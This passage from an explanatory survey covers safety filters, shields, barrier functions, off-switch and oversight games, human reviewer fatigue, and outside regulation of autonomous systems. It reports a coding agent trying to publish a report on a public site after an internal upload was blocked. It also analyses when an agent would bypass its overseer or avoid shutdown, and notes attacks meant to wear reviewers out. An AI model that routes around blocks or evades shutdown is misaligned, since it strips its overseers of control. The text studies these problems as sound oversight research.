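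The method needs each verdict to show how every possible setting would have performed. This is a reasonable requirement for a filter on harmful requests, because a person can tell whether a request was harmful whatever the filter decided. But when a robot is held back for inspection, no one learns whether it would have hit anyone. The proof also assumes the sequence of cases is fixed in advance, which is doubtful when users or the agent react to the controls. Overman and Bayati note that, for their own method, true labels are often sparse in practice or come from a separate judge that makes mistakes. Their results for noise and delay cover only part of that problem, because both assume every loss is eventually reported.

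## Blocking single actions and referring them to a person

An adjustable caution setting reacts only after some harm has happened. A regulator can act earlier by blocking any action it has already identified as dangerous, however strongly the agent prefers it. This requires a model of what is dangerous. When the model is uncertain about an action, the regulator can hold it and refer it to a person, who must be able to recognise danger and still be paying attention.

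### Propose, check, replace

An action filter sits between the agent and the world. In state $s$ the agent proposes an action $a$, and the filter checks whether it belongs to the set of admissible actions, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$. The action that runs is

$$\tilde{a} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) \\ \text{the nearest admissible action, or a fallback} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

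If a delivery robot proposes to pass a doorway at 1.5 metres per second where the limit is 1, the filter lowers the speed to 1. A turn into a closed street can't be scaled down, so the filter replaces it with a fallback such as stopping. The filter doesn't change the robot's policy, so the robot may propose the same turn again.

A shield is a filter that software builds from a logical rule. For example, if a robot starts with 10 units of charge, uses 1 per street, and must follow the rule "the battery never runs out away from the depot", the shield has to turn it back after five streets. Nothing has gone wrong at that point, but a sixth street would make the return impossible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) generates shields from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. A shield doesn't require information about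 the agent's internal workings. In the paper's experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned better.

The shield needs an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. Suppose cold weather doubles the battery's consumption and nobody updates the model. The shield now turns the robot back after three streets with 4 units left, but the trip home takes 6.

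For continuous motion, engineers use control barrier functions. *Learning Performance-Oriented Control Barrier Functions Under Complex Safety Constraints and Limited Actuation* (2024) gives the standard definition. Let the state $x$ change at the rate $f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the control, such as a speed. The designer chooses a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. A control is admissible if

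$$\nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) + \alpha\big(h(x)\big) \geq 0,$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The first term is the rate at which $h$ changes. The robot may approach the edge, but ever more slowly, and at the edge it may not go further. If it starts inside the region, it therefore stays there.

Suppose the robot must keep at least 1 metre from a person who is standing still. With $h = d - 1$ for distance $d$, and $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, the condition limits its approach speed to $0.5(d-1)$. The limit is 2 metres per second at 5 metres, 1 metre per second at 3 metres and 0.25 metres per second at 1.5 metres. The filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the admissible control closest to the proposed one.

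The filter depends on knowing the dynamics $f$ and $g$. If the person is walking toward the robot at 1.2 metres per second, the correct speed limit at 3 metres is −0.2 metres per second, so the robot should be backing away. A filter that models the person as stationary still lets it advance at 1 metre per second. The designer also has to find a region, smaller than the set of all collision-free states, from which a safe control always exists. For example, a robot moving toward a wall at 3 metres per second that can brake at only 1 metre per second squared needs 4.5 metres to stop, so at 2 metres from the wall no control can prevent a collision.

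The filter for a fleet is harder to compute because one robot's safe moves depend on where the others go. *A Differentiable Interior-Point Method in Single Precision* (2026) solves for all the agents' controls together. The nearest admissible action can also be a poor choice in the long run. Steering slightly left around a crate may lead the robot into a dead end, where the filter has to correct it at every step. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) learns to estimate the total future correction and uses that estimate to choose an action. The barrier remains a hard limit, and the estimate only guides the choice among the actions it allows, so a bad estimate wastes effort without letting an unsafe action through.

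Language-model agents pose a different problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that they are built to look for another way when something blocks them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which the company's coding agent, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped that too, but a filter that covered only the internal drive would have made matters worse by pushing the agent toward the public site.

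### Limits that change with the surroundings

A following distance that is safe in light traffic may be too short in heavy traffic. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) presents LILAC+, a filter whose limits depend on the inferred state of the environment. For a simulated car, that state consists of traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness, and sensor noise. A detector estimates the current state, and a predictor forecasts the next few.

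An action has to satisfy three constraints. One adapts limits such as the gap to the car in front to the current and predicted traffic. Another compares how fast conditions are expected to change with how fast the agent can safely adapt, judged by the largest recent change it handled without the fallback. If the ratio $\rho_t$ of these speeds is above 1, the limits tighten. The remaining constraint spreads a safety budget over the steps still to come, so that the cost of a step may not exceed

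$$\tau_t = \frac{B_t}{N_t} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + a R_t + b \max(0,\, \rho_t - 1)}.$$

Here $B_t$ is the unspent budget, $N_t$ the number of steps left, $R_t$ the predicted risk, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. If the delivery fleet has 2 incidents left in its budget and 400 trips to make, the allowance is 0.005 per trip, and the slow route just qualifies. If a forecast of heavy traffic doubles the denominator, the allowance drops to 0.0025 and neither route qualifies, so the robots need a fallback. The fleet can still exceed its budget, because a trip with an expected 0.005 incidents passes the check but uses up 1 if an incident occurs.

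Tomashevskiy tested the filter on a car merging onto a simulated highway while conditions changed sharply, in 30 runs from 10 random seeds.

| Method | Time steps in violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed limits removed 97% of the violations. Adapting the limits removed two thirds of the rest but reduced the reward by another 8%. The car with fixed limits kept more clearance overall and still had more violations, which suggests that LILAC+ applied caution where it was more useful. But the detector read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so the result is not evidence that a real car could infer them from its sensors. The safety argument also depends on accurate forecasts and on having at least one admissible action or workable fallback at every step.

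### The off-switch game

Unlike a filter, referral often needs the agent's cooperation, because the agent decides when to ask and may be able to get around the person. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when an agent has a reason to leave a person in charge. In their model, a robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person. The robot wants what is best for the person but is unsure of $U$. It can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to allow the action or switch the robot off.

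If the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

$$\Delta = \min\Big\{ \mathbb{E}[U \mid U > 0]\Pr(U > 0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U < 0]\Pr(U < 0) \Big\},$$

which is never negative. Suppose a shortcut has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −15. Acting immediately is worth 2.5 on average. Waiting is worth 7, because the person stops the robot in the bad case.

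But if the person gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, waiting is worth $7 - 11.5e$, and the robot does better to wait only if $e$ is below 39%. If the robot is 95% sure that the shortcut is good, that threshold falls to about 7%. A robot that is certain whether the shortcut is good has nothing to learn from the person's decision, so any chance of a mistake is a reason to bypass them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child turn it off. Their model of human error is more favorable to people than the fixed $e$ used here, because mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise.

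Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also find that an agent leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. Uncertainty isn't always enough, though, when the agent knows things the person doesn't, which is the case *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers. A robot that can see a clear road has a reason to avoid a person who would stop it because of an old map. In this model, even agents that assist perfectly rational people sometimes avoid shutdown, and adding a limited communication channel can make them defer less.

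### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game from one decision to many. At each step, a frozen, pretrained policy proposes an action. A separate learning layer, which acts as the agent in the game, chooses to *play* (go ahead) or *ask*. At the same time, the person chooses to *trust* or *oversee*.

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
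| Agent plays | The proposed action runs | The proposed action runs |
| Agent asks | The proposed action runs | The person may keep it, replace it or shut the system down |

The top right cell matters most because it shows that the person cannot override the agent if it chooses not to ask. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is too expensive or impossible, so protection depends entirely on the agent's willingness to ask. If the person always oversees and can only permit the action or shut the agent down, a single round becomes the off-switch game. However, the agent defers for a different reason. It learns from rewards when asking is beneficial, and it need not be uncertain about the person's wishes.

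The main theorem applies when the game is a Markov potential game. This means that one function, $\Phi$, tracks both players' incentives: whenever one of them changes policy and the other doesn't, that player's value changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$. The values then split into

$$V^{\text{AI}} = \Phi(\pi_{\text{AI}}, \pi_{\text{H}}) + U^{\text{AI}}(\pi_{\text{H}}), \qquad V^{\text{H}} = \Phi(\pi_{\text{AI}}, \pi_{\text{H}}) + U^{\text{H}}(\pi_{\text{AI}}),$$

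where each leftover term $U$ depends only on the other player's policy. The theorem also needs an "ask-burden" assumption, that $U^{\text{H}}$ doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to playing.

Suppose the agent makes that switch in one state and gains 2. The person's policy hasn't changed, so $U^{\text{AI}}$ hasn't either, and $\Phi$ must have risen by 2. The person's value changes by 2 plus the change in $U^{\text{H}}$, which by assumption is not negative. An agent that gains from more autonomy therefore cannot lower the person's value. The assumption rules out cases where, for example, the questions had kept the person informed and losing them cut $U^{\text{H}}$ by 5, which would leave the person 3 worse off.

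The theorem's assumptions already contain most of its conclusion. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give both players the same reward, which makes their values equal, and the theorem follows immediately. The theorem is better read as a specification for designers than as a finding about existing agents. It also compares two policies without limiting the harm under either.

In the experiments, the shared reward subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and a small one for each question and each review. The designer has to specify which actions are unsafe in each state, at least during training, and a shield needs much the same knowledge. Overman and Bayati also show that if each player's private interests differ from the shared reward by at most $\kappa$ per step, an agent's gain from autonomy can reduce the person's value by at most $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. This bound can be very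 loose. In one grid experiment, $\kappa$ was 0.5 and $\gamma$ was 0.99, so the bound allowed a loss of 200, although the penalty for a violation was 50 and the trained pair had no violations.

In the standard grid experiment, the frozen policy's usual route ran through three patches of lava that had appeared after its training. The overseer could only pick a random action that avoided the lava, but violations still fell from about 15% to zero, with each player intervening on about 28% of steps. This is encouraging, because an overseer who can recognise danger may be useful without knowing how to do the task.

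The more realistic test used 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants use tools such as email and payment services. Claude Opus 4.5 converted each task into a small map of about ten states, usually with two or three risky ones. Overman and Bayati used 114 tasks for training and held out 30. No people took part in the test. Both players were versions of Qwen3-30B, a language model with about 30 billion parameters, and each had its own small set of trainable weights.

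In one task a user asks the assistant to let tonight's party guests in through a smart lock from 8 pm. The assistant has to work out who was invited and when their access should end. Going ahead alone has an 80% chance of a penalty of 40 at the first decision and a 75% chance at the second, while each question and each review costs 3. Never asking earns −32 on average and always asking earns about −18. Asking only at the two risky decisions earns between 10 and 13 by these figures. (The paper gives 21, apparently because it undercounts the cost of asking.)

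Over ten training runs, the two models learned to do just that:

| | Start of training | After training: agent asks | After training: "human" oversees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky states | about 85% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe states | 40–50% | 3.9% | 2.7% |

The average reward on the held-out tasks rose from about −20 to 8.4. One run still asked at 19% of safe states.

This is good evidence that two models can learn to coordinate without communicating. It is weaker evidence that an agent can recognise danger, because the prompts told the agent to ask about ambiguous or risky steps, and the state descriptions often stated the problem ("no end time", in the smart-lock task). The simulation also assumed that oversight at a risky state always prevented the violation, and it did not model human fatigue.

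### Learning from an adviser which actions are safe

An agent in an unfamiliar place may have nobody to tell it which actions are dangerous, and trying them could be fatal. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) gives a simple example. One action gives a reward of 1 every round, and the other leads to a "trap", a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in cannot learn safely by trial, because it can't undo a wrong choice.

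The remedy is an extra action, delegation, which hands the current decision to an adviser. The adviser must never enter a trap and must have at least a small probability of taking the best action. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. It draws one according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. At each step, it takes the policy's action only if the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. Otherwise it delegates, watches what the adviser does and updates its beliefs.

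The agent can therefore do better than its adviser. If a human courier takes a safe alley on only one trip in 50, a robot that has learned this can use the alley every time, provided it is the best route. A robot that imitated the courier would also copy the other 49 choices.

Kosoy measures success by regret, the gap between the reward of the best possible policy and the agent's own. As the agent plans further ahead, its average regret per round shrinks toward zero, and it delegates a smaller share of its decisions. With a planning horizon of 10,000 rounds, leaving out constants, it loses about a tenth of the maximum reward and delegates about ten times. But the constants are large. Ten hypotheses alone multiply the regret bound by about 39, and the horizon would have to be about 23 billion rounds to bring the bound back to a tenth of the maximum reward. The result shows that safe learning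 is possible under these assumptions, but gives little idea of how fast it would be in practice.

It also requires a finite number of states. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) allows infinitely many by having the agent apply what it learned in similar states and ask for help when a state looks unfamiliar. The agent eventually performs about as well as its mentor while asking less and less often, but unlike Kosoy's, it isn't guaranteed to do better. The bound on its regret also weakens quickly as more numbers are needed to describe a state. After a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, the bound on average regret is about 3% when a state is described by one number and over 50% when it takes ten. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves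 that, in general, an agent that asks on a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero can do arbitrarily badly, even with a mentor who can always avoid catastrophe.

The requirement that the adviser never lose long-term value is hard to meet when disaster is approaching, because every delay loses some value and the adviser would have to already know the best response. An extension of the theory separates dangerous states, where a catastrophe may happen at any step, from safe ones, where the threat is over. The adviser may lose a little value in dangerous states but must remain reliable in safe ones, and must have some chance of endorsing the right step when it comes up.

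In one example, a disaster has a 1 in 100,000 chance of striking at each step until someone enters a 20-digit binary code. An adviser who types at random needs around a million steps, so the disaster almost certainly comes first. But the adviser can recognise the right code on the screen. An agent with ten candidate codes can type each one and let the adviser decide whether to submit it, which takes about 400 steps and leaves roughly a 0.4% chance of disaster. If the adviser could not recognise the code either, the guarantee would fail.

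### The limits of human attention

Real reviewers perform much worse than these advisers. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 97% of its requests for permission. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They caught only six commands that the automated check had missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89% to 89.6%.

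Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Other evidence is consistent with these figures. In a preregistered experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed actions case by case approved 40% of the overreaching actions they were shown. In the initial sample, people who wrote their own rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the case-by-case reviewers.

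Poor requests are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of single commands. Plans may contain more to object to, but people probably also judge them better, which would be a reason to ask about fewer, larger decisions.

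*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model to argue that a system that asks a person about every action can produce worse outcomes than one that asks five times, because each question uses up the person's attention. Anthropic's figures give a rough break-even point. If a fresh reviewer catches 17% of dangerous commands and a tired one catches 5%, asking about a few selected actions is better as long as the selection includes the dangerous one at least 30% of the time.

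Fatigue also changes the off-switch calculation. Suppose a reviewer approves every good shortcut and, like the testers, 86% of the bad ones. In the earlier example, waiting is then worth 3.1, which is more than the 2.5 for acting immediately but less than the 7 for waiting with a perfect reviewer. The agent still has a reason to ask, since the reviewer rarely blocks it, but the person gets little protection, so frequent asking is weak evidence of safety. Approvals are also poor training data. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue, and an agent that learns from its adviser, as Kosoy's does, could conclude from a tired adviser's approvals that dangerous actions are safe.

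Attackers can exploit this too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or to show them harmless-looking summaries. An alert reviewer can also be wrong, as one of Waymo's remote assistants was.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists several remedies, such as rotating reviewers between tasks, matching them to work they understand, and barring people from reviewing output they stand to benefit from. Its most useful suggestion for a regulator is to plant known errors, which measures how many a reviewer catches. A reliable estimate takes many planted errors, since a reviewer who catches 12 of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. When the rate drops, the operator can bring in a fresh reviewer or send the reviewer fewer cases, much as Utah's acne pilot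 moves to a weekly sample.

Claude Code now leaves routine decisions to the automated check and returns to manual approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A person therefore takes over approval when the agent keeps running into limits, and will have seen few requests by then.

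## Regulating a system from outside, without access to its workings

A city that licenses delivery robots usually can't stop an action before it happens, as a reviewer who sees each proposed action can. It doesn't own the software and can't retrain it, and it hears of each trip only after it is over. It can watch the robots on the street and change the conditions they work under, such as the maps they use, the software version, the districts they enter and the size of the fleet. It has to judge the risk from the robots' behaviour, and it knows less about them than the company that built them.

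### Inferring hidden risks from behaviour

*CENTRY* assumes that the regulator cannot see the system's parameters, safeguards or policy. At each step $t$, the regulator records what the system perceived, $x_t$, and what it did, $a_t$. The regulator intervenes through a regulatory action, $c_t$, which changes the system's data, hardware or model. For example, the regulator might remove an unreliable source from an assistant's library, cut the computing power available for planning, or switch to a more cautious model. The system still chooses its next action, but with the changed data, hardware or model.

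Most public authorities have less access than this. A city would need the robots' camera feeds to know what the robots perceived, and it can rarely replace a company's training data.

Banerjee and Raju divide the hidden state behind the behaviour into four parts:

$$z_t = \big(z_t^{F},\; z_t^{D},\; z_t^{H},\; z_t^{M}\big)$$

The first part, $z_t^F$, represents the fast interactions between the system and its surroundings. The others represent slowly changing risks in the data, the hardware and the model. After each interaction, the monitor updates its estimate of each part and the uncertainty of that estimate.

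The difference in speed helps the monitor tell a passing disturbance from a lasting fault. In the simplest version, each part's next value is a fixed fraction of its current value plus noise. After five steps, about 3% of a disturbance remains if the fast part keeps half its value at each step, compared with 95% if a slow part keeps 99%. A sudden shower that makes the robots brake early should therefore show up in the fast part, and an outdated map that sends them down the wrong street for months in the data part.

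If roadworks lasted three months, the basic model might wrongly attribute their effects to the system's data, hardware or model, because it has no component for slow changes in the surroundings. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that the deployment environment enters the basic model only indirectly, and they suggest adding more components.

The monitor then reduces each slow estimate to a risk rating, $\rho_t^{(j)}$, between 0 and 1, using a method the designer must choose. In the paper's illustration, the rating is the probability that the hidden quantity is above zero. An estimate of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25 is two standard deviations above zero, which gives a rating of 0.977. The regulatory action depends only on these ratings, and the designer can ensure that a higher rating never leads to a weaker intervention.

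In the example, an assistant answers clinicians' questions about medicines. When asked about taking two drugs together, it replies that no special review or monitoring is needed and cites no source. The monitor rates the data at 0.977 (limit 0.3), the hardware at 0.011 (limit 0.2) and the model at 0.036 (limit 0.2). Only the data exceeds its limit, so the monitor leaves the hardware and model alone. Because the data rating is above 0.9, the monitor applies its strictest data rule, which cuts off a source of doubtful origin and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may answer with high confidence.

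Before any new answer arrives, the monitor then forecasts that the data rating will fall to about 0.02, based on an assumed formula for how the intervention works. The predicted share of cautious answers is 96.1% after the intervention, compared with 96% before the odd answer appeared. The example gives no forecast for leaving the source in place, so it can't show how much the intervention helped.

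### Surprising behaviour and risky behaviour

*CENTRY* measures surprise by how improbable an interaction was under the monitor's own forecast:

$$S_t = -\ln p(y_t \mid \text{earlier interactions and interventions}), \qquad y_t = (x_t, a_t)$$

The monitor had assigned a 4% probability to the assistant's confident, unsourced style of answer, so the surprise was $-\ln 0.04$, or 3.22. This exceeded the threshold for a closer look, 2.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 8%.

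A high surprise value means only that the forecast was poor. A robot that stops for ten minutes to let a carnival parade pass produces a high value but does no harm. Any steady harm also becomes less surprising the longer it lasts, because the monitor keeps learning. If a robot clips a shop sign at the same corner on 30% of its trips, each collision has a surprise of only 1.2 once the monitor has learned that rate.

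For this reason, Banerjee and Raju use surprise only to decide which interactions to investigate further. The monitor calculates the risk ratings at every step, surprising or not, and the ratings determine the intervention.

Surprise still affects the regulator indirectly, because the regulator learns which interventions to prefer by minimising a weighted sum of future surprise, excess risk and the cost of intervening. If the weight on surprise is large, the regulator may favour changes that make the system more predictable without making it safer. An operator could avoid this by setting that weight to zero.

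### Keeping every risk within budget

Each component has its own budget, $B^{(j)}$. *CENTRY* aims to keep all three risks within budget at every step up to a horizon $T$, with high probability:

$$\Pr\big(R_{t+k}^{(j)} \leq B^{(j)} \;\text{ for all } j \text{ and all } k = 1, \dots, T \;\big|\; \text{history}\big) \geq 1 - \delta$$

This is stricter than a limit on each week separately, because a single excess in any component at any step counts as a failure.

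The proof divides the permitted failure probability $\delta$ among the components and steps. Let $\hat{p}_{j,k}$ be the forecast probability that component $j$ will be over budget $k$ steps ahead, and let $\varepsilon$ be the most by which a forecast can understate the true probability. The requirement holds if

$$\hat{p}_{j,k} + \varepsilon \leq \delta_{j,k} \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{j,k} \delta_{j,k} \leq \delta,$$

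because the chance that at least one thing goes wrong is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

With three components, a horizon of ten weeks and $\delta = 5\%$, there are 30 ways to fail, and dividing the 5% equally gives each a share of 0.17%. If the forecasts can be too low by 0.1 percentage points, they must stay below 0.07%. If they can be too low by 0.2 points, even a forecast of zero is not low enough, and the guarantee is lost.

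An error probability as low as 0.17% is hard to confirm by counting, because it takes about 1,800 cases without a failure. Each case also needs an audit or a controlled test, because nobody can directly observe whether the data component was over budget.

The guarantee also depends on having an adequate intervention. If the risk comes from the robots' maps and the city can only lower their speed, there may be no action that brings the forecast down far enough. Another of the paper's theorems shows how often interventions have to work. Suppose one component is over budget, an effective intervention lowers its risk by at least 0.2 on average, and each of the three risks can grow by up to 0.1 when the intervention fails. The intervention must then work with probability at least

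$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.2} = 60\%$$

to guarantee that total risk doesn't rise on average. Only trials on the actual system can establish that figure.

Several of the long-run theorems apply to the ratings, which can fall while the true risk stays high. Banerjee and Raju bound the probability that the true risk is over budget by adding the probability that a rating exceeds its limit to the probability that it looks acceptable when the true risk is over budget. If these are 2% and 1%, the bound is 3%. The theorem on detection delay makes the stronger assumption that the monitor is given the new trend in the hidden risk as soon as the trend begins, which removes much of the difficulty of detection.

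*CENTRY* carefully specifies what an outside regulator would need, but it has no experimental support yet, only proofs and an illustration with invented numbers. Banerjee and Raju propose a sensible plan for testing it. Testers would damage one component at a time, for example by degrading the data, and check whether the right rating rises while the others hold steady.

### Can behaviour show which component is at fault?

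Suppose bad data and a bad model each raise the robots' error count in exactly the same way. The regulator sees three more errors than usual, with a noise variance of 1. Before looking, it was less sure about the data than about the model, and gave their hidden risks variances of 4 and 1. Standard Bayesian updating then attributes

$$\frac{4}{4+1+1} \times 3 = 2 \quad \text{errors to the data and} \quad \frac{1}{4+1+1} \times 3 = 0.5 \quad \text{to the model.}$$

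The monitor attributes four times as much error to the data as to the model, whichever one failed. More error counts of the same kind make its estimate of the total more certain, but the four-to-one split never changes, because it comes entirely from the regulator's prior beliefs.

To tell faults apart, the regulator needs several measurements that the faults affect differently. An outdated map might cause three extra wrong turns and one extra late delivery per day, while a slow processor might cause only late deliveries, so the regulator can distinguish them. But if a faulty software version causes six extra wrong turns and two extra late deliveries per day, it looks just like a map that is twice as outdated.

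Banerjee and Raju state this condition using a matrix $W$, whose columns describe how each hidden quantity changes the observed measurements. If $\Omega$ is the covariance of the noise, $W^\top \Omega^{-1} W$ must be invertible. This means no column of $W$ can be a linear combination of the others, which requires at least as many measurements as hidden quantities.

In the best case, where the marks don't overlap at all and only one component has shifted, the paper gives a sufficient number of independent observations for telling two suspects apart with probability $1 - \delta$:

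$$N \geq \frac{8}{m^2} \ln\frac{7}{\delta}$$

Here $m$ is the size of the shift relative to the noise. For 95% confidence, 40 observations are enough when $m = 1$, but about 4,000 are needed when $m = 0.1$. That is ten weeks of trips for a fleet making 400 a week, and longer if the trips aren't independent.

Intervening provides better evidence than watching. The city could return a random half of the robots to last month's map and compare the two halves. *CENTRY* can learn from a database of past cases that draws on such tests, audits and incident investigations. A new case becomes a training example only after later evidence supports the explanation, so that the monitor isn't trained on its own unconfirmed guesses. However, *CENTRY* chooses the intervention for each component separately and may change two at once, in which case the regulator can't tell which change helped.

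Sometimes a rise in incidents has no single cause. Suppose the fleet has 0.5 incidents per 100 trips with either an old map or new software alone, but 4 with both, because the new software relies more on the map. Undoing either change removes the extra 3.5 incidents. Any division of those incidents between map and software is a convention, so Banerjee and Raju call their split of risk into components an operational allocation that makes no claim about independent causes.

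A regulator can rank the possible causes of harm from a system's behaviour alone, and a well-designed intervention can show which change reduces that harm. This is often enough if the aim is to stop the incidents. A court deciding whether the map supplier or the software company should pay would need more evidence, such as internal logs and tests of each part.

### Capping how fast a technology may grow

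A regulator who can't locate the source of a risk may still be able to limit how far it spreads. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator who controls only the scale of a technology, meaning how widely a firm has deployed it or how far the firm has developed it. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator about whether the technology is safe, and may know much more.

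Both can learn by doing or by waiting. Learning by doing means increasing the scale to see how the technology behaves in wider use, which risks irreversibly spreading something harmful. Learning by waiting means holding the scale steady while time passes, which delays the benefits. The two can depend on each other, since some side effects appear only after both wide use and enough time.

In the model, the technology is either beneficial or harmful, and its scale can never decrease. Society's payoff in each period, $v$, rises with scale if the technology is beneficial and falls if it is harmful. The firm's payoff is $g(v)$, where $g$ is increasing and convex with $g(0) = 0$. The convexity reflects either that others bear part of the harm or that the firm gets an outsized share of the gains, and it makes the firm more willing than society to take risks.

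To find the speed limit, the regulator works out what it would do if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information. It picks a path of scales $\ell_1 \leq \ell_2 \leq \dots \leq \ell_T$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta^{\,t-1}\, v(\theta, \ell_t)\right],$$

where $\theta$ records whether the technology is beneficial and $\beta$ discounts later periods. This path becomes the cap. The firm may choose any scale up to the cap without charge and faces a prohibitive penalty above it. The cap is adaptive because the path depends on what the regulator learns along the way.

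### A two-year example

Suppose a company wants to sell delivery robots to shops in a city and can't recall them afterwards. The city thinks there is a 60% chance that they are safe. If they are dangerous, crowding makes the harm grow faster than the number of robots. The city's yearly payoffs are:

| Robots in use | If safe (60%) | If dangerous (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
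| 1,000 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| 4,000 | 4 | −10 | −1.6 |

The second year opens with a winter. If at least 1,000 robots are in use by then, the winter shows whether they are safe on ice. Ignoring discounting, selling 4,000 at once yields −1.6 a year, or −3.2 in total. Starting with 1,000 yields 0.2 in the first year. After the winter, the city allows 4,000 if the robots are safe and holds the number at 1,000 if they aren't, which yields $0.6 \times 4 - 0.4 \times 1 = 2$ in the second year, for a total of 2.2. Waiting a year and starting with 1,000 just before the winter would yield 2. The city therefore caps sales at 1,000 in the first year and raises the cap to 4,000 only if the winter shows that the robots are safe.

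Suppose the company bears only a tenth of any harm. Without the cap, it would sell 4,000 immediately, because its expected payoff would be 4, compared with 2.92 if it started small. With the cap, it sells 1,000 first and bases later sales on the evidence, and the city gets its 2.2.

Now suppose the company secretly finds out before the first sale whether the robots are safe. If they are dangerous, it sells none because it would lose money, and the city avoids the harm. If they are safe, it sells up to the cap each year and the city gets 5. The city's average rises to $0.6 \times 5 = 3$, although it never learns what the company knew.

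This is the idea behind the worst-case theorem. The company might know no more than the city, in which case no scheme of caps, taxes or subsidies can do better than the city running the technology itself. No scheme can therefore guarantee more than 2.2. The cap achieves this guarantee because the company is more willing to take risks than the city. Considering the first year alone, the company stops selling only when it thinks the chance of safety is below about 9%, while the city would want it to stop below 50%. So whenever the company holds back on its own, the city would also want it to, given the same information. The proof extends this argument to many periods, in which holding back also keeps later options open.

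A tax works less reliably. A yearly tax of 0.3 per thousand robots would persuade this company to start small, but a company that bears almost none of the harm would pay the tax and sell 4,000 at once. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, had already studied this danger in a model where firms learn only by doing. In what they call weak optimism, the firm is hopeful enough to continue, but a regulator with the same belief would stop. Each month without a disaster can increase this optimism. They show that, in the worst case, a tax that rises with development can leave the regulator with unboundedly bad results, and that a hard quota prevents this.

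### Why the regulator has no reason to change the rule later

A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where a different rule for the future would do at least as well against every kind of firm and better against some. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe three ways a policy can fail this test. The firm may speed up or hold back to influence the next rule. The regulator may rule out possibilities that were the only reason for part of the policy. Or the technology may grow to a scale at which the regulator no longer wants to carry out what it announced.

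When there are finitely many possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is provably the only time-consistent policy with the best worst-case guarantee, apart from payments that affect nobody's choices. The robot example shows why other policies don't qualify.

If the city keeps the cap and adds the tax of 0.3, a company that receives only 1% of the benefits and bears 1% of the harms would sell nothing, and the city would get 0 instead of the guaranteed 2.2. If the city instead adds a subsidy of 0.2 a year for any company with at least 1,000 robots in use, it is still guaranteed 2.2. But a company that knows its robots are dangerous would lose only 0.1 a year on them, so it would sell 1,000 to collect the subsidy. The city would then do better to cancel the subsidy as soon as it could, and companies would expect it to. The cap alone gives the city no such reason to break its commitment.

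This matters to an authority that can't bind its successors. But the theorem assumes that the successors have the same aims, so it doesn't protect against lobbying or a new council that cares less about pedestrians.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The 2.2 is an average based on the city's own beliefs. If the robots are dangerous and the company doesn't know it, the city still loses 1 each year. The guarantee holds however the company learns and for every convex $g$, but only if the city's figures are right. If the city had put the chance of safety at 45%, the right cap for the first year would have been zero.

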